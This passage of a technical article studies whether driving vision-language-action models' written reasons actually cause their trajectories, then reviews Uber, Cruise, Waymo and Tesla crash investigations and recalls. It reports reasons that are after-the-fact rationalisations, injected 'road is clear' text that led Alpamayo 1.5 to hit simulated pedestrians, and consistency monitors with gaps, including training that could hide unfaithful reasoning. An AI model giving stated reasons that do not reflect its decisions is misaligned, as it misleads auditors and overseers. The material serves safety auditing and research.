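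Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues compared different ways of connecting the parts of a jointly trained stack, then built a network of the second kind in *PARA-Drive* (2024). Its mapping, forecasting and occupancy modules run alongside the planner and use the same features. The modules help shape those features during training, but the planner does not use their displayed outputs, so developers can switch them off while the car drives.

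Other designs fall in between. GM's trajectory generator uses both the features and the decoded tracks and maps, so deleting a track might change the plan a lot or not at all, and only a test would show which. Even in a strict modular stack, the planner can ignore fields it receives, and the interface doesn't show why perception produced a box.

Models also vary in how their written reasons connect to their actions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes this connection in several VLAs. OmniDrive's planning head does not take the reasoning as input. ORION's planner receives a "planning token" from the language model instead of the text. AutoVLA generates its text, then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent movements. Nvidia's Alpamayo models generate a single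 sentence, and a diffusion planner then uses the network's internal features for both the sentence and the images.

In ORION, AutoVLA and Alpamayo, the reasoning can influence the trajectory, but the planner also has other information and may rely on that instead. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, calls after-the-fact rationalisation the core risk of reasons that describe the scene, because a separate planner may have produced the action.

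### Rewriting the reasons

Manalu and colleagues tested four VLAs by changing the text and keeping everything else fixed. They let each model generate its reason, edited it, fed the edited version back in and had the model produce a trajectory from it. Any change of wording might disturb a network slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{D}(a_{\text{edited}},\, a_{\text{own}}) - \mathcal{D}(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\, a_{\text{own}})$$

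Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the average distance between two trajectories, and $a_{\text{own}}$ is the trajectory that follows the model's unedited reason. The table gives $\Delta$ as a percentage of the change that blanking the cameras caused in the same model. The first two edits remove the content of the reason, and the other three change the decision in it.

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
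|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION depend mostly on some normal-looking text being present. Reversing ORION's stated decision changed the trajectory no more than paraphrasing it did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded strongly to all three changes of meaning. Deleting its stated reason had almost no effect, so the planner apparently reaches much the same decision from the images alone. However, a wrong reason can still lead it to a wrong trajectory.

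Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between reasons and actions weak because even the strongest change of meaning, rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5, had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison understates the influence of the reasons, since blanking the cameras removes the road, traffic and signals all at once, while an edit changes one decision. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory an average of 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which could be the difference between stopping short of a pedestrian and hitting her.

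They also compared the models' unedited reasons with their trajectories. When AutoVLA's reason included a move left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The trajectory matched the reason in 71 of 155 such scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo R1, both slightly worse than a coin toss.

AutoVLA's stated reasoning matches its trajectory but hardly affects it. This is possible because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the reasoning and the trajectory can each follow it independently. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning does affect its trajectory, although the two often don't match.

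Alpamayo's low score may also be partly due to the measure, which uses only the side on which the trajectory ends. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left around an obstacle still ends up to the right of its initial heading. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision was to nudge left, but its trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of its initial heading because the lane curved. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved 1.5 m to the left, as stated.

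In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object a model had named in its reason. None of the new reasons described the missing object as still present, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the trajectory did not always change to match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's decision changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

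### Text that steers without its meaning

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested ORION and the same two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. They first measured how often each model's text and action agreed about speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. ORION had the highest agreement overall, between 74 and 100 percent in every type of scene and at every distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13 percent when approaching a stopped car, partly because it slowed early and kept generating text about slowing down when it was already crawling.

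On an empty road, they then replaced ORION's text with a passage that had once accompanied braking, and the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 m. It fell by 0.43 m when they shuffled the passage's words into nonsense, and by 0.85 m when they replaced the passage with the word "depicts" repeated. The text affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. An auditor who knew only that ORION's words and actions agree, and that changing the words changes the action, could easily have concluded that the words explain the action.

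Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 m, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers inserted text about the imaginary car at every step, the vehicle was 20 m behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo R1's responses were three to five times weaker.

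The most worrying results came from tests that placed obstacles in the simulated road. Without added text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. When given text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a stationary car in every trial. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the camera input when an obstacle is not visually prominent.

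Letting stated reasons influence the driving has been described as a trade-off. An auditor can learn something about the driving from a stated reason only if the reason influences it, but that influence also allows a mistake in the reason to cause a crash.

Written reasons also tend to leave out uncertainty. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found that Alpamayo R1 generated phrases like "since the lane ahead is clear" with essentially the same confidence whether its images were clean or badly corrupted. Such a phrase gives a single estimate without its uncertainty. If the planner relies on it, the end-to-end policy has the same weakness as a modular interface that passes on only its top guess.

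### Why tests of the same models disagree

Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog or lighting changes to 1,996 recorded scenes and compared Alpamayo R1's outputs with those for the clean images. When the explanation changed by even one word, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. The distances they report, 21.8 m and 4.1 m, combine all 64 points of the trajectory, so the typical shift per point was about 2.7 m when the explanation changed and 0.5 m when it did not.

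Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link between the explanation and the action correlational, so it doesn't establish that the explanation shapes the action. Noise that hides the car ahead could change the explanation and the trajectory separately. Random sampling could also contribute. Each pair of runs started from the same random seed, but a longer explanation may use up more random numbers, which would give the diffusion planner different initial noise.

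Priyadershi and Frtunikj also prevented R1 from generating an explanation, and its average displacement error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 m. Generating text therefore seems to help R1 drive. The text could help for reasons other than its meaning, as AutoVLA's dependence on the mere presence of text suggests. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also caution that they changed how many tokens R1 could generate, which is not quite the same as switching off its reasoning.

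Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, describe Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as ornamental, nearly the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues concluded. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, they replaced the model's stated reason with five incompatible ones, including an emergency stop for a red light and turns to the left and right. The trajectory did not visibly change, even when they also hid the camera images and the car's recent motion from the model.

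The two results may differ for several reasons. Chembu and colleagues used one scene and judged the effect by eye from plotted trajectories, where a shift of 0.3 or 0.4 m would be hard to see. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated images unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text, so they call their effect sizes upper bounds. But strong visual evidence can't explain why Chembu and colleagues found no effect with the cameras hidden. They would also have found no effect if their edits never reached the planner. Nguyen and colleagues' edits clearly reached it, and when they passed the model's own text through the same procedure, the predicted trajectory stayed exactly the same.

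Manalu and colleagues' experiment is the best guide to how much Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons influence its driving, because it used 349 recorded real-world events in the format Alpamayo was built for. It suggests that the influence is moderate. Nguyen and colleagues' obstacle tests suggest that the influence is greatest where the visual evidence is weakest.

The masking test is a small part of *CausalDriveBench*, which mainly tests whether models understand what causes a car's behaviour. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only if she stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about such scenes. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6 percent. The best driving VLA scored 69.3 percent, and random guessing would score 45.8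 percent. Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 36.9 percent, although answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

Across the 13 models, those that answered the questions more accurately did not drive noticeably better. The correlation between accuracy and trajectory error was about −0.1, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A comparison across models also can't show whether any one model's stated reasons cause its actions.

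The planning tests with altered scenes are more informative. Chembu and colleagues gave the models a hypothetical change, such as the light having turned red, and asked for a new trajectory. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7 percent of cases. WiseAD, the most responsive model, adapted in the right direction in 48.7 percent. The changes appeared only in the text, while the images still showed the original scene, so a model that gives camera input more weight than text would also do badly, though that weighting might be safer in a real car.

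### Holding the car to its stated reason

A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't influence the action, because a monitor can treat it as a specification and raise an alarm when the trajectory doesn't match it. *Drive the Thoughts* examines this idea using 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, which drove in simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings.

The researchers first judged the reasons without looking at the trajectories. They called a reason reliable if the cameras supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the claims justified the manoeuvre. Fifty reasons, a third of the total, failed, and 43 of those included a claim that the cameras did not support, such as identifying a vehicle in the next lane as the lead vehicle. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only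 16 of 42.

In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable reasons, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. So 74 of the 150 reasons, about half, were both reliable and followed. Seven of the 26 inconsistent trajectories were unsafe (27 percent), compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3 percent). The gap is large, but it is based on nine unsafe trajectories, and one person labelled most of the data.

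To detect inconsistencies automatically, the researchers gave a language model the written reason and a list of the car's planned positions and speeds. It scored their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. This produced many false alarms on curves, where ordinary lane keeping can look like a sideways manoeuvre. Their lane-aware monitor therefore uses a detailed map. It lists the routes available from the car's current position and picks the one closest to the planned trajectory:

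$$\text{route} = \arg\min_{j} \sum_k e_{k,j}^2$$

where $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance between point $k$ of the trajectory and the centre of route $j$. The language model then also receives the car's offset from the centre of that lane at each point, and can distinguish a nudge from a bend in the road.

They scored the monitors with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of inconsistencies caught):

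$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Adding the lane information raised F1 for all four language models tested, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. The best version caught 21 of the 26 inconsistencies, with four false alarms.

The consistency monitor was much less precise as a safety alarm. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their stated reasons, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have accepted them. The monitor also has no information about other road users, so it can only infer from the car's own speed whether the car is keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead.

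Speed is also a problem, because the policy produces a new plan ten times a second. One of the language models took 3.75 seconds per check, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 56 m. The only model that nearly kept up took a tenth of a second per check, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 consistent pairs. In a test with another model, requiring two alarms in a row reduced false alarms but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

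All these scores apply to reasons that people had already judged reliable. A deployed monitor would have to screen out the unreliable third of reasons by itself. If the stated reason is "keep going, the lane is clear" but a pedestrian is standing in the lane, a trajectory consistent with that reason would hit the pedestrian.

### Training for better reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of the Alpamayo driving model from before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. On 200 scenes, the later checkpoint often produced better trajectories even where its stated reasons were unchanged or worse. Foutter and colleagues argue that reasoning can improve a model's driving without reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.

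Their remedy is to reward consistent reasoning directly. Their driving model generates a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before its trajectory. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links: from the images to the description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the manoeuvre, and from both the justification and the manoeuvre to the trajectory. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when a link between $u$ and $v$ is consistent and 0 when it is not, the whole output is consistent only if

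$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v) = 1$$

For training, they replaced this all-or-nothing score with the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's estimated probabilities, so improving a single link also raised the reward. When the model was trained on American roads and tested on German ones, 61.4 percent of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 percent for a version rewarded only for accurate trajectories and 57.5 percent for one that used a language model to compare its reasons with expert reasons. Average displacement error was slightly higher with the consistency reward than with the accuracy-only reward, at 4.32 m compared with 4.17 m.

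Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final outputs, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini's labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Foutter and colleagues also used image editing to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Their model's reasoning and trajectory were both appropriate and agreed with each other in 7.6 percent of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 percent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes.

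Consistency is also necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, as they point out. If a model computes its trajectory through the steps it writes down, every link should hold. But a model could compute the trajectory directly from the images and generate matching steps separately, and $\mathcal{F}$ would still equal 1. Training for consistency could make unfaithful reasons harder to spot, since it removes the contradictions that would reveal them.

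Results from Alpamayo offer some hope that this can be avoided. Nvidia trained version 1.5 with reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between reasons and actions, and both Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found that the text influences the driving more in version 1.5 than in R1. The reward may explain the difference, but Nguyen and colleagues note that version 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data.

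### What an auditor can infer

If a car passes dangerously close to the pedestrian at the kerb, the conclusions an auditor can draw from the recordings depend on how the intermediate output was connected to the plan.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A strict modular interface has no entry for her | The planner had no information about her | Why perception missed her |
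| A side display shows her | The network's features held enough information to locate her | Whether the planner used it |
| A side display doesn't show her | The display module failed to find her | Whether the features held weaker evidence of her |
| The written reason mentions her | The model generated text about her | Whether the plan would have differed without her |
| The trajectory contradicts the written reason | The reason does not describe this plan | Whether the plan was unsafe |
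| Editing the reason changes the plan as its meaning would suggest, and a paraphrase does not | The reason could influence the plan in this scene | Whether it was true, or would matter in another scene |

The last row is the strongest evidence available for a written reason. To obtain it, the auditor has to rerun the policy at the recorded moment, which requires the raw sensor data, the exact version of the network, the random seed and a way to insert new text. The auditor should also try shuffled text, since ORION braked in response to nonsense text. In a strict modular stack, the logged interface and a copy of the planner are enough, provided the log includes any internal state the planner carries over from earlier moments.

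*Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) reports that Motional, a robotaxi developer, and researchers at MIT have built a system that lets self-driving cars explain their decisions in real time. A live explanation could help a supervising driver even if it didn't influence the plan, just as a screen of detected pedestrians could. For an audit, however, Motional's explanations would need the same kind of intervention test as Alpamayo's.

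## What crash investigations and recalls could trace

Two US federal agencies examine crashes that involve automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and issues recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, investigates suspected defects and receives manufacturers' recall reports. Their documents give some idea of how far an outsider can trace a failure through a modular stack or an end-to-end policy, though the cases differ in many ways besides architecture.

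### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This is one of the two fatal crashes that Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues partly attribute to the assumption that perception is exact. Uber's software was a modular stack. The company gave investigators its recordings of the whole trip, and in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* they list what the stack produced:

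| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
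| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert and gradual slowdown |

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected her, about 350 feet (107 m) away, and it hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

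The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified her, it therefore treated her as a new object with no known velocity.

A rough calculation shows how much information this can waste. If a tracker measures a position at times $t_i$, each time with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, a straight-line fit gives the velocity with a standard deviation of

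$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average time. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3 m and the tracker takes ten measurements a second. Two measurements give a velocity error of 4.2 m/s, which is far too large to distinguish a person walking at 1.4 m/s from one standing still. One second of measurements reduces the error to about 0.3 m/s, and three seconds to 0.06 m/s.

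The log shows that the software discarded important uncertainty after each change of class. It could not determine her velocity, yet it made a definite prediction that she would stay where she was. The repeated switching also indicated that the classification was uncertain, but the forecaster used only the latest label.

Keeping her track history might not have been enough. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the forecaster had up to a second of history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The goal it assumed for a bicycle apparently outweighed her measured movement across the road. The software also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her speed, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified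 her as one. Passing class probabilities forward would have helped only if the classifier had given "pedestrian" some probability.

### The second without braking

When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent and needless manoeuvres, and relied on the human operator to react. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only when doing so would prevent a collision, not just soften one.

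The delay is easy to blame, but it probably cost less than the 4.4 seconds between detecting her and recognising the emergency. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up to 5 m/s³. If the car had started to brake immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (Both figures assume that the car started from no braking, about 22 m away.)

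After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. It then simulated the crash with a newer version, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself. Because it tested the changes together, the result doesn't show which of them would have saved the pedestrian.

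The NTSB had better evidence about another safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. It was in effect a simple independent checker, but Uber switched it off during tests because its radar and the radar of Uber's system could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially.

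### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise (2024) published two inquiries into the accident in a single regulatory filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data.

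Exponent found that the Cruise car had detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly for about 35 seconds before the human-driven car hit her. When she paused in the next lane, the paths it predicted for her and the human-driven car became consistent with a collision. The planner checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own, not whether the two conflicted with each other. A forecast of the whole scene could have included that collision, though predicting where it would throw her is much harder.

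The car classified her only intermittently once she was tumbling over the other car. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. To avoid her completely, it would have had to request braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

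The car drove on because its software misjudged where it had been hit. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software inferred a side impact, which led the car to pull over. It located the impact from the latest tracking data, which came from the lidar sensors. These detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and the car moved off.

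Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor. But by Exponent's account, correcting either one would probably have kept the car still, so an investigator could just as easily have called the map error the root cause.

Uncertainty about the point of impact could have made a difference here. Suppose that driving on with a person under the car is 1,000 times as costly as blocking the lane. If $p$ is the probability that someone is under the car, and $C_{\text{block}}$ and $C_{\text{drag}}$ are the two costs, the car should pull over only if

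$$p < \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{drag}}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

When the label is "side", moving would be justified if $p$ were 0.01 percent but disastrous if $p$ were 20 percent. A rule that depends only on the label would give the same action in both cases.

The software also never properly used the view from the car's left wide-angle camera, which showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. It briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car could otherwise have moved as much as 100 feet.

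Exponent's engineers could work this out because they spent several days at Cruise, where they reviewed the output of perception, prediction and planning frame by frame and questioned the people who built the system. They still relied on data Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that it was complete.

### What Cruise's regulators received

By the morning after the accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise met with several government agencies that day, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Quinn Emanuel found that staff meant to disclose the dragging by playing a 45-second video and letting it "speak for itself". The dragging was visible in one of the video's nine camera views. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly, and nobody from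 Cruise mentioned the dragging.

At a later meeting, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the same video without interruptions. They noticed the dragging and asked about it, according to Luu's notes. NHTSA received a copy that afternoon. But Cruise left the dragging out of the written report it sent NHTSA about an hour later, and out of a second report eight days after that. Nobody had told the paralegal who submitted the second report that anything needed adding.

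The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on 24 October, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The firm had not interviewed any regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) judges Cruise's treatment of the press and public more harshly, and thinks the company eventually misled them on purpose. He also notes that GM was one of Quinn Emanuel's clients and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about GM's role.

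Cruise's logs were readable, but at first they were useful only to Cruise. Officials needed the recording, a working connection and some indication of which of the nine views to watch.

The public received even less information. Smith points out that the published version of Exponent's analysis blacks out even the number of cameras on the car. A more important redaction covers a section of about seven pages on the car's behaviour after the collision, including its title. Readers learn that the software got the pedestrian's location wrong, but they cannot follow the analysis or find out whether the software had attached any confidence to its answer.

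### Errors named in recall filings

Recall filings are much shorter than these investigations, and manufacturers write them about their own products, but some are specific. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* covers software on 300 Cruise driving systems, including one in a car that ran into the back of an articulated bus on 23 March 2023. In a fuller account published by NHTSA, Cruise explained that the car first detected both sections of the bus, and then the rear section hid the front one. The bus slowed, but the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash* quotes Cruise as acknowledging that the car braked too late.

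A tracker's uncertainty about a hidden object should grow with time. If the front of the bus had been braking at 3 m/s² for two seconds, it would have been 6 m short of where a constant-speed prediction put it. The software gave this old inference more weight than a new measurement of the rear section, which was right in front of the car and slowing. In Tempe, Uber's software had made the opposite mistake by discarding good earlier measurements when a label changed. In both cases, well-calibrated uncertainties would have given the tracker a principled way to weigh old evidence against new.

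Waymo has filed several recalls of its own. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 driving systems and concerns software that mispredicted a towed vehicle's motion. Waymo later recalled all 672 cars in its fleet after an empty one hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, Waymo lists the driving software and the map as the affected components. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added a hard road edge to the map between such poles and the drivable surface, according to WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self driving vehicles* (2024).

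Neither fix explains why the car drove into a large, stationary object. The safety blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) traces the problem to a "low damage score" for utility poles. If the score was the cause, passing uncertainty forward would not have helped, because the car could have located the pole exactly and still scored hitting it as minor damage. The blogger asks how the score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing, and suspects that the car drove safely down the middle of the alley and the fault appeared only when it pulled over towards a pole. Testing could easily miss that combination.

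In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers Waymo's later recall over school buses, the company reports that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo then mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which suggests a conflict between two driving rules more than a failure to see the bus.

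Descriptions of the fixes are less detailed. Waymo had usually released the corrected software before it filed the report, eight weeks earlier for the towed vehicle and six months earlier for a recall of 1,212 systems described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Early repairs are good for safety, but NHTSA then receives the formal description of a fault after the faulty version is no longer in use. In the utility pole case, NHTSA (2024) recorded that Waymo had repaired all affected vehicles by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. "Repaired" means that the cars had received the update, which is weaker evidence than a track test like Thatcham's.

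### Red lights and redacted records

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still needs a supervising driver, is the best-known end-to-end policy to come under official investigation. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas with FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, according to a Xinhua report republished in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Xinhua described the 2025 inquiry as a preliminary evaluation that could lead to a recall.

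Those reports describe what the cars did. Some owners complained that FSD had misidentified traffic lights or had failed to stop fully at a red one. An investigator would want to know which error occurred, because a car that mistakes red for green needs a different repair from one that detects red and drives on. A modular stack's log would normally contain the signal state that the planner received. A side output of an end-to-end policy could show "red" even if the plan had not depended on it, so investigators would have to rerun the policy with the light altered to see whether the plan changes.

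NHTSA was still opening new inquiries into Tesla in 2026. One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, as TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports. In another, opened on 9 October, NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles, four reports and no crashes. At that stage NHTSA was only deciding whether to grant the petition, and its summary describes the behaviour without suggesting a cause.

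Records of individual crashes can be even less informative. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was on but redacted part of the data. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths and asked how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Autopilot is an older and simpler product than FSD, so a record that doesn't distinguish between them cannot show that an end-to-end policy was driving.

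### Differences besides architecture

These cases come from different stages of an inquiry, so they favour modular stacks less than they appear to. Investigators could trace the Tempe and San Francisco failures to particular predictions and rules, while the Tesla documents describe only what the car did. But the NTSB and Exponent had finished their technical analyses, and Waymo was explaining faults its own engineers had already found. The Tesla documents mostly record the opening of an inquiry, when a regulator can usually describe only a behaviour, whatever software the car runs. Even after Waymo had named its software and map as the affected components, NHTSA's summary of the problem was simply that the cars "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object".

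Access to data differed at least as much. Uber gave investigators recordings of the entire trip, and they could check the car's movements against data from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders. No published inquiry among these cases gave outside engineers comparable access to FSD, including the raw sensor data, the exact network and the means to rerun it. With that access, engineers might trace a failure much of the way back to its cause, or they might find that end-to-end policies are as opaque as critics believe.

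Human supervision complicates the record further. When a driverless car crashes, the company running it has to look for a fault in the software or the map, but in a crash under FSD, the driver is always another possible cause. The Uber car in Tempe also had a human operator, and although its log was detailed, the NTSB's statement of probable cause centres on her failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its decision to cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

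That breadth is useful because a readable log makes it easy to blame a single module. The discarded track history is an excellent example of lost uncertainty, but the pedestrian's death could as easily be attributed to the missing goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, the braking rules, the disabled Volvo system or the distracted operator. A log records what every module produced, but ranking the causes requires tests that change one thing at a time. Of the tests the NTSB reports, only those of Volvo's braking did so.

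The cases are also few and unrepresentative. The two full investigations followed unusually severe crashes. The fleets range from a few hundred Cruise cars to nearly three million Teslas, so the number of reports about each company is weak evidence of which design is safer. A company that explains its faults openly also has a longer public list of them than one that redacts its records.

Two Cruise crashes come closest to a controlled comparison. Cruise's account of its March 2023 bus crash was specific enough for an outsider to understand which inference had failed. Seven months later, after another crash, Cruise had the same kind of modular stack and better recordings, but its two written reports to NHTSA omitted the most important fact about the accident.

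## What can be shown before deployment

Authorities that approve cars before they go on sale can't work backwards from a failure the way crash investigators do, and they increasingly rely on safety cases. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a safety case in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

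A developer might claim that a car will not hit pedestrians who step off a kerb at night. With a modular stack, the developer can split this into a claim about each module: perception locates pedestrians to within half a metre, the forecaster assigns a high enough probability to their crossing, and the planner leaves enough room. The developer can test each module separately, but then has to argue that the modules work together. With an end-to-end policy, the developer would have to split the claim by situation, such as dark clothing, rain or parked vans, and test the whole car in each. This avoids having to argue that separate modules work together, but a successful stop doesn't show why the car stopped, so the authority has less reason to expect the same result in an untested situation.

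### From a limit on the car to a limit on one module

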